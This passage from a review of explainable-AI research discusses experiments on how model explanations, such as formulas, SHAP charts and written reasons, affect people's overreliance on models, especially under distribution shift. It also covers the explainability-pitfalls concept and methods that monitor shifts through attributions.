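The largest experiments close to this design are about apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for four experiments. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, with the dollar value it put on each feature, while others saw only a box marked "model". In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but they built both versions to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from what it predicted.

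In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. Most of them then priced twelve more apartments with the model's help, while a comparison group worked without a model. For each apartment, those with the model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Like the loan applicant who was new to Bank B, it is strange only in its combination of features, since three bathrooms and 726 square feet are each ordinary. The model priced it at $1.5 million. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers are confident that this was far too high.

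The experiment varied both the explanation and how unusual the apartment was. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. Those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, which barely corrected the model's error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced nearly the same result. The model predicted $150,000, and people who saw the two-feature formula estimated $146,000 on average.

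The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. For this apartment, people who saw the formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction than people who saw the closed box, but their estimates were less accurate. People who had no model estimated its price more accurately than either group. On the ordinary apartments, however, people with a model were more accurate than people without one.

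These results are the best evidence from human participants that showing how a model works can do more harm on unusual cases than on ordinary ones. They are not conclusive, because the researchers analysed the ordinary and unusual apartments separately, and finding a significant effect on one kind but not the other does not prove that the two effects differ. The results also depend heavily on a single invented apartment, which participants always saw last.

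The third experiment did not reproduce the effect. This time, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices on their own before they learned anything about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

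Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who adopts the prediction has a weight of 1. In this experiment, people who saw the formula and people who did not corrected the model's errors on the unusual apartments equally well.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. One is information overload. A formula on the screen may distract people from the apartment, whereas people who have already priced it themselves have probably noticed its odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula could guess the prediction accurately, so their guess for the three-bathroom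 apartment was much too high as a price. Those who saw the closed box wrongly assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, which gave them a lower and better starting point.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and therefore the anchor. Again, people who saw the formula corrected the errors less, both for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one of 350 square feet. But this difference disappeared when an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

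The effect of the message suggests that the problem was attention more than trust, and the questionnaire answers support this. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature closed box. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly, although people who saw the formula again failed to correct the error. An explanation can evidently increase overreliance without increasing the trust that people report.

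Showing people a linear model's formula differs from showing them a feature attribution, because the formula describes the model exactly and is the same for every apartment. SHAP would produce a separate chart for each apartment. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, the chart for the three-bathroom apartment would show the bathrooms adding $350,000 × (3 − 1.5) = $525,000 to the predicted price. A bar of that size might draw attention to the odd layout, or it might look like a good reason for a high price. We can't tell which from the experiments, because no participant saw such a chart. The participants were also laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

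### Doctors and biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested image explanations in a survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

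Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate this loss.

The study varied the explanation and the quality of the model, but not the patient population. It is still relevant to distribution shift, which can also make a model systematically wrong. Trained clinicians could look at the explanations and still follow a bad model, which is good evidence that the explanations failed as a warning. The study is not evidence that explanations increased overreliance, because the biased predictions harmed clinicians' decisions even without explanations, and the harm was not significantly greater in the group that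 saw them.

The prediction also seems to matter more than the saliency map when the model is sound. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The study did not compare cases the model was built for with cases it was not. It also presented the three conditions one after another, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

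The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight compared LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with the counterfactual explanations, but higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

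### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created a real distribution shift and measured how people responded to it. They trained simple linear classifiers for three tasks, each time leaving part of the population out of the training data. The tasks were predicting whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying a person's profession from a short online biography.

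| Task | Cases in the training data | Cases left out | Model's accuracy, familiar and left-out cases | Accuracy of people alone, familiar and left-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 | 68.4% and 55.0% | 60.9% and 55.9% |
| Reoffending | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 | 65.5% and 56.1% | 60.0% and 54.5% |
| Profession | 281 characters or more | Shorter | 84.1% and 76.6% | 63.5% and 68.4% |

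For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk, and each person judged ten familiar and ten left-out cases. Some saw the model's prediction with the important features coloured by whether they counted for or against it, which is a simple feature attribution. Others saw an interactive version that let them change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see the effect on the prediction. Further groups saw explanations only during a short training phase, and one group never saw the model.

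The results give some support to the hope that people become more critical of a model on cases it was not built for. In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less often with its wrong predictions about young defendants, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The reoffending task showed the same pattern, though agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in only half of the groups.

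But the lower agreement does not prove that people recognised the model's weakness, because in the pretrial task agreement also fell in the group that never saw the model. In that group, agreement only means that a person happened to give the same answer as the model, so some of the decline must come from the cases themselves. People and the classifier probably used similar signs to assess older defendants, such as a long record of arrests, and differed more on young ones.

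In the profession task, by contrast, overall agreement with the model was slightly higher on the short biographies, by less than four points, even though the model was less accurate on them. The difference was statistically significant only for people who saw the coloured features in both the training and main phases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people rely on the model more when a short text gives them too little information. Short texts may make people less confident, but people working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. In most groups, agreement with wrong predictions was no higher on short biographies. The increase came mainly from people accepting more of the model's correct answers, which is desirable.

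The study varied the shift and the kind of explanation, but no group saw predictions without an explanation, so it can't show whether the coloured features raised acceptance. People who saw the predictions and coloured features while deciding agreed with more of the wrong predictions on left-out cases than people who had no help at that point. This was clearest for the short biographies and for young defendants in the pretrial task. The researchers think the main reason was the predicted answer, not the colours.

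Interactive explanations, which let people experiment with the model, did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions on familiar or left-out cases compared with static explanations, and they did not make people more accurate. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people who had the interactive version were more likely to call the model's help useful, so a company that judged the feature by a user survey would have kept it.

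Experimenting also changed what people paid attention to. In the pretrial task, people who used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offence among the features that influenced them most, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. The researchers had used age to create the shift, so anyone who moved the age slider below 25 in the pretrial task saw the model's answer for a group missing from its training data, and nothing on the screen marked it as a guess.

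*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues describe it as a study of people who know about the shift. It was not a study of whether attributions change how people respond to the shift.

### Presence or content?

If people trust a model more simply because an explanation is present, the effect should be about the same on familiar and shifted data. If they respond to the explanation's content, the effect could differ, because a shift can change which features an attribution highlights.

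Some evidence suggests that extra information about a system can make people trust it more, whatever the information consists of. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports experiments in which people compared the sizes of large crowds and identified similar-looking animals with the help of a machine learning system. Four different types of information about the system all increased trust in its recommendations. People also trusted incorrect recommendations on tasks that they usually got right by themselves, even if they knew a lot about machine learning or could see that the system was not confident. The experiments did not vary how much the cases differed from those the system was built for.

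*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one by its content. When the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The critique also cites a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations led readers to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Such text is much easier to read than a SHAP chart, so it may affect trust more.

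But people do sometimes respond to an explanation's content, and this can lower their trust. Students had less trust in the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow after they saw its LIME explanations. In pilot interviews by Liu and colleagues, participants tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One participant saw that the model treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would violate the terms of release, but considered drugs a minor offence and decided against the model. Another could not understand why the model treated a violent offence as a good sign. The researchers suggest that people charged with serious crimes may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. If so, this participant doubted the model because of a real pattern.

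A reader's intuition is therefore an unreliable test, but readers do react to strange reasons. On shifted data, that reaction could make D negative if the attribution highlights something visibly absurd, such as a tree branch in a photograph of an animal. It would not help Nadia, the loan officer, because her chart lists only reasonable features. It also matters little when people can check the answer themselves, as the quality testers did when they rejected dog breed classifiers mainly for their wrong predictions.

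### Explanations for people who trust too little

People also make avoidable errors when they ignore a good model, and an explanation might prevent some of these errors by increasing trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that chooses when to explain itself based on how much the user currently trusts it (*Adjust for Trust*).

In the experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant. For each problem, they first decided alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final decision. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

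Without any adjustment, reliance depended strongly on trust. The figures below are for doctors, and count only problems on which the doctor's first answer differed from the assistant's:

| | Share of doctors' responses |
|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis, trust high | 26% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis, trust lower | 8% |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis, trust low | 68% |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis, trust not low | 40% |

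Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant give reasons for its answer only when the user's trust was low. This reduced underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. When trust was high, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance. These adjustments cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance but did not help people who trusted the assistant too little.

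This is good evidence that explanations do not always do harm, and it shows that their timing matters. However, the explanations were written reasons rather than attributions, and the researchers varied when people saw them, not whether the data had shifted. The assistant's answers came from the same random procedure throughout each session, so its reliability stayed about the same.

A distribution shift would remove that stability, and the method could then backfire. Suppose a diagnostic model is deployed at a new hospital and makes more errors there. Doctors notice and trust it less. An assistant that follows the rule would respond to the low trust by giving reasons to believe its answers, just when the doctors had good reason to doubt them. Avoiding this would require checking whether trust had fallen below the level that the assistant's current accuracy justified.

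Two other features of the experiments are hard to reproduce at work. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Participants also reported their trust each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not predict moments of high or low trust accurately enough.

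### A recent test with language models as judges

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) combined explanations with out-of-distribution inputs, but used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges in place of human readers without expert knowledge. The model being explained forecasts the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. The same two language models also turned the SHAP scores for each forecast into short written explanations.

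In one experiment, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. They chose the right range 35.8% of the time when they saw only the features and the forecast, and 38.3% when they also saw the SHAP scores. Their average confidence was 3.33 and 3.41 on a five-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. When they also saw figures on the model's past accuracy, they were right 41.7% of the time and their average confidence was 3.81. With a written explanation as well, accuracy was 39.2% and confidence was 3.92, but neither change from adding the explanation was significant.

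Another experiment compared real explanations with text that had no useful content. Lukassen and colleagues conclude from it that the presence of text raised confidence, not its content. This agrees with the evidence from human studies that the presence of an explanation has an effect. However, the written explanations in the error-estimation task did not raise confidence significantly beyond the SHAP scores and accuracy figures.

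In the out-of-distribution experiment, the researchers altered the inputs and had the language models write new explanations for the resulting forecasts. The judges appeared less able to flag unreliable forecasts when they had a written explanation. The explanations seem to have made strange inputs sound normal, because a fluent writer can find a plausible reason for almost any number.

If people behaved in the same way, written explanations would make users less likely to notice a bad forecast. But showing that explanations do more harm on shifted data would require a larger drop in suspicion on the altered inputs than on ordinary ones, because a judge who became less suspicious of every forecast would also flag fewer of the altered ones.

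Language models may also react to text differently from people, and in this study the two models judged explanations that one of them had written. The result is more relevant to software that turns SHAP scores into prose than to the scores themselves. A person who sees only a chart of the scores still has to work out an explanation for them, and may notice that no explanation fits.

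## What does the explainability pitfalls argument claim, and how far does it reach?

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from researchers who did not intend to mislead anyone. If such an explanation still leads people to trust a wrong output, the computer scientists Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl call the effect an explainability pitfall. They introduced the term in a preprint, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), and revised the argument for the journal *Patterns* under the same title (2024).

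Explainability pitfalls are unanticipated negative effects of adding AI explanations, and they occur even when nobody intends to manipulate users. The paper's examples include misplaced trust, overestimating what an AI system can do, and relying too much on one form of explanation. The 2021 version also lists underestimating the system.

Ehsan and Riedl argue that adding an explanation changes how people reason about a system, which can create dangers the designers did not foresee. They stress that the explanations themselves are not the pitfalls. A pitfall does not always lead to harm, and any harm appears only after people have used the explanation and behaved in ways the designers did not expect. A developer would therefore not find that harm by testing whether the scores describe the model accurately.

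The definition covers only part of what can go wrong for Nadia, the loan officer. If her chart makes her more confident in a rejection based on the old loan limit, that is a pitfall, because the developers meant the chart to help her and it made matters worse. But if she would have signed the rejection anyway, the chart only failed to warn her. The pitfalls argument is about explanations that create unwarranted trust, which a useless explanation may not do.

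### Pitfalls and dark patterns

Ehsan and Riedl contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, a term that the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. They were concerned with interfaces that purposefully deceive users for somebody else's benefit, and they imagined examples in five existing categories of dark pattern:

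| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | A click on "Why was this recommended to me?" opens the explanation and also an advertisement |
| Obstruction | The explanation is so long and technical that most people give up on it |
| Sneaking | A navigation app explains its route by naming shops along the way |
| Interface interference | A financial advice program hides explanations by default |
| Forced action | An online shop gives its reasons for a recommendation only after the customer has ordered |

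One example in the paper is close to Nadia's situation. A system that assesses creditworthiness could protect the bank's reputation by showing the bank employee only reasons that nobody can contest. Nadia might see the same chart whether the bank had removed the embarrassing reasons, which would be a dark pattern, or the developers had simply chosen the features they thought she would find useful, which would be a potential pitfall.

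Explainability pitfalls differ from dark patterns in intent. Ehsan and Riedl argue that intent can also come from perverse incentives, such as when a company puts its product's growth ahead of responsible use. They add that anyone who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by creating it on purpose.

### The robot that printed numbers

Ehsan and Riedl base their argument on one experiment, which Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Who in XAI*. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped in a protective dome on another planet. To survive, they needed a robot to fetch food from a depot across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They could watch the robot on video but not control it.

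There were three robots, and all of them took exactly the same actions. Only their explanations differed:

- The rationale robot gave reasons for its actions in everyday language.
- The action robot only stated what it was doing, for example "I will move right".
- The number robot printed a row of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, which come from a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Each Q-value is the program's learned estimate of how good an action is in a given situation. The program chooses the action with the highest value. For instance, if the values for up, down, left and right were 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the robot would move right. The values show how highly the program rates each action but not why, such as whether moving right avoids a boulder or leads to the depot.

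The study's participants were 96 students on a university AI course, who had an AI background, and 83 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who did not. A screening test confirmed that the students knew the basics of AI and that the others had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched six videos, which showed each robot succeeding once and failing once. They then ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed, and explained each ranking in writing.

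Both groups liked the rationale robot best overall. The comparison between the other two robots is the one that matters for the pitfalls argument:

| Quality | Preferred by AI students | Preferred by people without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Number robot | No clear preference |
| Confidence in the robot | No clear preference | Action robot |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear preference | Action robot |
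| Friendliness | Action robot | Action robot |
| Understandability | Action robot | Action robot |

The AI students rated the number robot as more intelligent than the action robot, although they found it harder to understand. Their comments suggest that they took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm. Some wrote that mathematics had an "aura of intelligence". Many also expected to use the numbers later to find faults in the robot, even though they couldn't interpret them yet. A few did work out that the robot chose the action with the highest number.

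Some people without an AI background reached a similar view for a different reason. They thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". The researchers had included the number robot only as a baseline and had not expected the numbers to impress anyone, so the result fits the definition of a pitfall.

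The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only the AI students ranked the number robot above the action robot, and only on intelligence, where they ranked the rationale robot higher still. For the other group, the evidence of faith in numbers comes mainly from written comments. The participants also had to rank three robots that behaved identically, so they had to invent a difference in intelligence. They made no decisions that could have shown whether they relied more on the number robot.

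The students were also partly right that the numbers revealed a calculation. The Q-values determined the robot's actions, whereas a separate language model produced the rationale robot's sentences, which were designed to sound like the reasons a person would give. Of the three explanations, the numbers were the most direct description of the mechanism, but the students wrongly assumed that they would also help diagnose failures.

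### From the robot to attributions on shifted data

The robot experiment did not test SHAP, LIME or saliency maps, and it did not involve a distribution shift. Applying its result to Nadia's chart requires an argument with three premises:

1. Numerical scores and heat maps look as if they could help diagnose a model's faults.
2. They look just as orderly when the input or the setting is unfamiliar to the model.
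3. People take an orderly explanation as a sign of a competent model.

If all three are true, people will trust a model because of its explanations even where it no longer works.

The AI students' comments are direct evidence that people see diagnostic value in numbers they can't interpret. The experiment produced no such evidence for heat maps. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why data scientists trust SHAP too much, but they did not test this.

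Calculations and tests on models give good support to the claim that explanations stay orderly. The loan applicant whose combination of features was new to Bank B got the same chart she would have got at Bank A, and a network trained only on digits produced roughly shirt-shaped maps for pictures of shirts. But there are exceptions, since twelve active loans would produce a conspicuously large score, and some maps of animals in new places highlighted tree branches.

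The best evidence that people mistake a well-presented explanation for a good model comes from an experiment on discrimination. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam using a single rule, that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most people in the data passed, this rule is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8%.

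The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. Another group also saw the model's accuracy. The group with the most information also saw charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

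| | Most information | The other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |

The group with the most information also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least, averaging 25.3 and 16.8 on a questionnaire. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, but 12 of 28 people in the group with the least information noticed a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups.

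This is direct evidence that accurate but irrelevant information can increase trust and overreliance. Correll and colleagues also describe earlier work on an "XAI halo effect", in which people assume that a model is about as good as its explanation. But the experiment does not show that attributions increase trust and overreliance. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores because the scores would have exposed the model's use of race and gender. Here, an attribution could have given people the warning they needed. The candidates also came from the same data as the model, so the experiment did not involve a distribution shift.

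No experiment in the pitfalls literature tests all three premises together. Even if all three are true, they imply only that explanations raise trust by about the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, not that people become more gullible after a shift.

### Is the concept too broad?

The definition of an explainability pitfall covers any unintended harm from any explanation, which makes it hard to prove wrong. It includes people trusting a model too much after seeing an explanation and, by the 2021 examples, people underestimating the model. A bank can't use this definition to work out whether SHAP charts will mislead its loan officers.

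Ehsan and Riedl largely concede this. They write that nobody yet knows enough to predict when, how and why an explanation will have such effects. They argue that people need a concept of a problem before they can detect it, and must detect it before they can reduce it. This justifies naming the problem and looking for cases, but it does not make the concept a theory. They also call for a taxonomy of pitfalls, which might eventually support predictions.

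Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) offer something close to such a taxonomy in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. They list seven properties that can make an explanation harmful: it can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. The possible harms include wrong decisions, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. Many of their examples are about credit. Approximate SHAP may give high scores to different features when it is run with different random seeds. A credit officer who receives 20 SHAP scores may not understand them and so may ignore a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

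This list is more useful than the general definition for checking a particular explanation, but someone using it could easily miss a distribution shift. Nadia's chart is faithful to the program, stable and easy to read, and nobody has cherry-picked its contents. The only item that might apply is "irrelevant", which Martens and colleagues use for explanations that don't fit the context or the user's needs. To judge the chart irrelevant, someone would already have to know that the lending rules had changed.

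### Does intent matter?

The distinction between pitfalls and dark patterns depends on the designers' intent, which outsiders can rarely observe. A bank may show SHAP charts because it wants its staff to understand the program, because it has noticed that staff with charts raise fewer objections, or for both reasons. If perverse incentives count as intent, many ordinary commercial decisions fall between the two categories.

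Even a well-intentioned designer may be unable to avoid a dark pattern. Chromik and colleagues point out that a model may have hundreds of input variables. Listing all of them overwhelms the user, and listing only a few gives a biased picture of the model. Their collection of dark patterns includes both practices.

Later writers have not always kept explainability pitfalls distinct from dark patterns. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites the 2021 preprint as a warning that companies could use explanations strategically to make people act against their own interests, which describes dark patterns. Correll and colleagues deliberately chose misleading information for their experiment, but they use the result to warn designers who do not intend to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, since participants could not see the researchers' intentions and would presumably have reacted the same way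 to the same screen from a well-meaning designer.

Ehsan and Riedl reply that without a separate term, people would have to speak of "unintentional dark patterns", which is a contradiction. They also say that lack of intent does not excuse designers, who have a duty to look for pitfalls. The distinction is probably most useful for choosing a remedy, since rules against deception may deter a company that hides its reasons on purpose, but a company that does harm by accident needs to test its explanations on users.

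### Explanations that help

The pitfalls argument would be hard to defend if it implied that explanations are harmful in general, because they sometimes help. Students trusted the snow classifier less after they saw its LIME explanations, and reasons given at the right moment helped doctors accept correct diagnoses. Even the robot experiment showed a small, unexpected benefit. People without an AI background valued the action robot's plain statements because they could check that the robot was doing what it said.

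Ehsan and Riedl claim only that harm can occur despite good intentions, and such examples do not contradict that. Martens and colleagues likewise call explainable AI vital while warning against using it indiscriminately. A claim this modest gives a bank little guidance. It is a reason to test SHAP charts on loan officers before relying on them, but not to expect a bad result.

### How to avoid pitfalls

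Ehsan and Riedl do not believe that anyone can eliminate pitfalls completely, and they make proposals at three levels to reduce the risk.

Researchers should study how people with different backgrounds, including education and profession, interpret explanations. The robot experiment supports this, because the two groups admired the numbers for different reasons. A label explaining the Q-values might have corrected the students' expectations but meant nothing to the other group.

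Designers should encourage people to reflect on an explanation before they accept it. Ehsan and Riedl cite psychological research in which people accepted explanations without conscious attention when nothing required effort. They recommend seamful design, which reveals selected imperfections of a system, and "what if" questions that let users see how a different input would change the output. Ehsan and colleagues also suggest prompts and delays that interrupt quick judgments, though they warn that people become less satisfied if they constantly have to think hard. The evidence for "what if" questions is not encouraging so far, because the interactive explanations that Liu and colleagues tested did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions.

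Organisations should train designers and users to recognise pitfalls. For example, a training session could show users cases in which the robot's numbers are wrong or meaningless. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that managers ask what the worst possible headline about their product would be. They hope this will help companies resist pressure to release products quickly and repair the damage later.

Ehsan and Riedl did not test these proposals. How to measure the effect of the training is one of three open questions in the 2021 preprint, and the question appears again in the 2024 version.

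### Improve explanations or replace them?

Anik and Bunt (2026) develop the idea further in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They reviewed the literature and sorted pitfalls into effects on users, such as overreliance and frustration, and faults in the design, such as too much information or no indication of what to do next. They argue that designers should look for likely pitfalls before building an explanation, rather than waiting to find them in an evaluation.

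Anik and Bunt illustrate this with their own study, in which 32 people assessed AI systems using descriptions of the training data. Detailed descriptions led to more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding than summaries did. They also took more mental effort, but participants preferred them anyway. Anik and Bunt did not observe a clear pitfall, but they see a risk that people with detailed descriptions overestimated how much they understood.

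That risk is plausible, but the researchers could not confirm it because they had no reliable measure of what participants really understood. The example also shows how flexible the concept is, because if a disappointing result is evidence of a pitfall and a good result may hide one, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that an explanation is safe. Comparing people's confidence with their actual understanding, as Anik and Bunt recommend, would help to answer that.

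Their practical suggestions include labels that state what an explanation cannot do, regular audits and a shared register of known pitfalls. A label on Nadia's chart could read "These scores do not confirm that the decision is correct." That would be true of every application, so it would not show her that Ahmed's was different.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the 2026 critique of the field, calls for a more radical change. It argues that when an explanation is added to a complex model after training, a version detailed enough to be accurate is too hard for most users to follow, while a simpler one leaves out or distorts what the model does. If this is right, better design can replace one pitfall with another but can't eliminate them.

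The critique therefore proposes that experts in each field should test and certify AI systems, and that users should rely on the certificate instead of an explanation. It compares this with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors use safely because clinical trials have shown that it works, even though nobody fully understands how. It would leave technical analysis of models to developers, and it accepts that explanation tools help them find bugs, which fits the evidence from the newsgroup and X-ray classifiers.

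The dilemma is less relevant to distribution shift than it seems. The formula in the simple loan example is accurate and easy to understand, but its explanation contains nothing about the new limit. Certification has a similar gap. Experts who tested the bank's program in 2020 would have been right to approve its three-loan limit, but their certificate would have been out of date a year later. A certificate can protect users from a shift only if it states the conditions under which it is valid and somebody checks whether those conditions still hold.

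## Can many attributions analysed together detect a shift?

A certificate for a model is reliable only if somebody keeps checking that its conditions still hold, and attributions can help. A bank's software can compare the attributions for this month's applicants with those for past applicants, which a loan officer with a single chart cannot do. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turn this comparison into a test in *Explanation Shift*. They define explanation shift as a statistical difference between a model's attributions on new data and its attributions on reference data.

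### Training a classifier on explanations

The test requires a trained model, reference cases from the same population as the training data, and a batch of new cases. It does not require the correct answers for the new cases.

1. Compute SHAP values for the reference cases, which Mougan and colleagues hold back from training.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases with the same model.
3. Put both sets in one table, with a row of SHAP values for each case, and label the rows 0 for reference and 1 for new.
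4. Train a second classifier, the detector, on half of the rows to predict the label from the SHAP values alone.
5. Measure how well the detector separates the two sets in the other half. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random new case a higher score than a random reference case.

An AUC near 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, so the test detects no shift. If the AUC is clearly higher, the detector's weights show which features' attributions have changed. Mougan and colleagues use a linear detector because its weights are easy to read.

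A constructed example shows how testing attributions differs from testing inputs or predictions. The model is f = x₁ + x₂, and it ignores a third feature, x₃. In the reference data, x₁ averages 2 and x₂ averages 5, so the SHAP values for the three features are x₁ − 2, x₂ − 5 and 0, respectively.

| | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Prediction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 3, 4, 10 | 7 | +1, −1, 0 |
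| x₃ rises by 20 | 3, 4, 30 | 7 | +1, −1, 0 |
| x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1 | 4, 3, 10 | 7 | +2, −2, 0 |

If x₃ rises by 20 in every new case, which cannot affect any prediction, a test on the inputs raises an alarm but a test on the attributions does not. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1 in every case, a test on the predictions detects no change, but the average attribution rises from 0 to 1 for x₁ and falls from 0 to −1 for x₂.

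This works only if the software keeps the old baseline. If it took the averages from the new cases, they would be 3 and 4, and the attributions would go back to +1 and −1.

The alarm also doesn't mean the model has become less accurate. If the correct answer is still x₁ + x₂, the predictions are as good as before.

In general, attributions contain at least as much information about a shift as the predictions, and at most as much as the inputs. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, so if the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of attributions must change too. With a fixed model and baseline, the attributions can change only if the inputs do, so a test on attributions cannot find a shift that is absent from the inputs. Its advantage is that it can ignore changes that are irrelevant to the model and make some of the others easier to detect.

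### Comparisons with other tests

Attributions can make a new correlation between features easier to detect. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two unrelated features. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution as before, but the two had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each set, a test on each feature separately found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

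Each feature gets half the credit for the product, so its attribution is about ½x₁x₂. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of x₁x₂ equals their correlation. The average attribution therefore rose from 0 to about 0.1 when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.2.

Mougan's 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares the method with several alternatives. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two features. In another, Mougan trained income models on census data that left out one ethnic group, then added a growing share of that group to the new data. The figures below show how closely each measure followed the size of the shift, where 1 means the measure rose in exact proportion to the shift.

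| What the monitor compares | New correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
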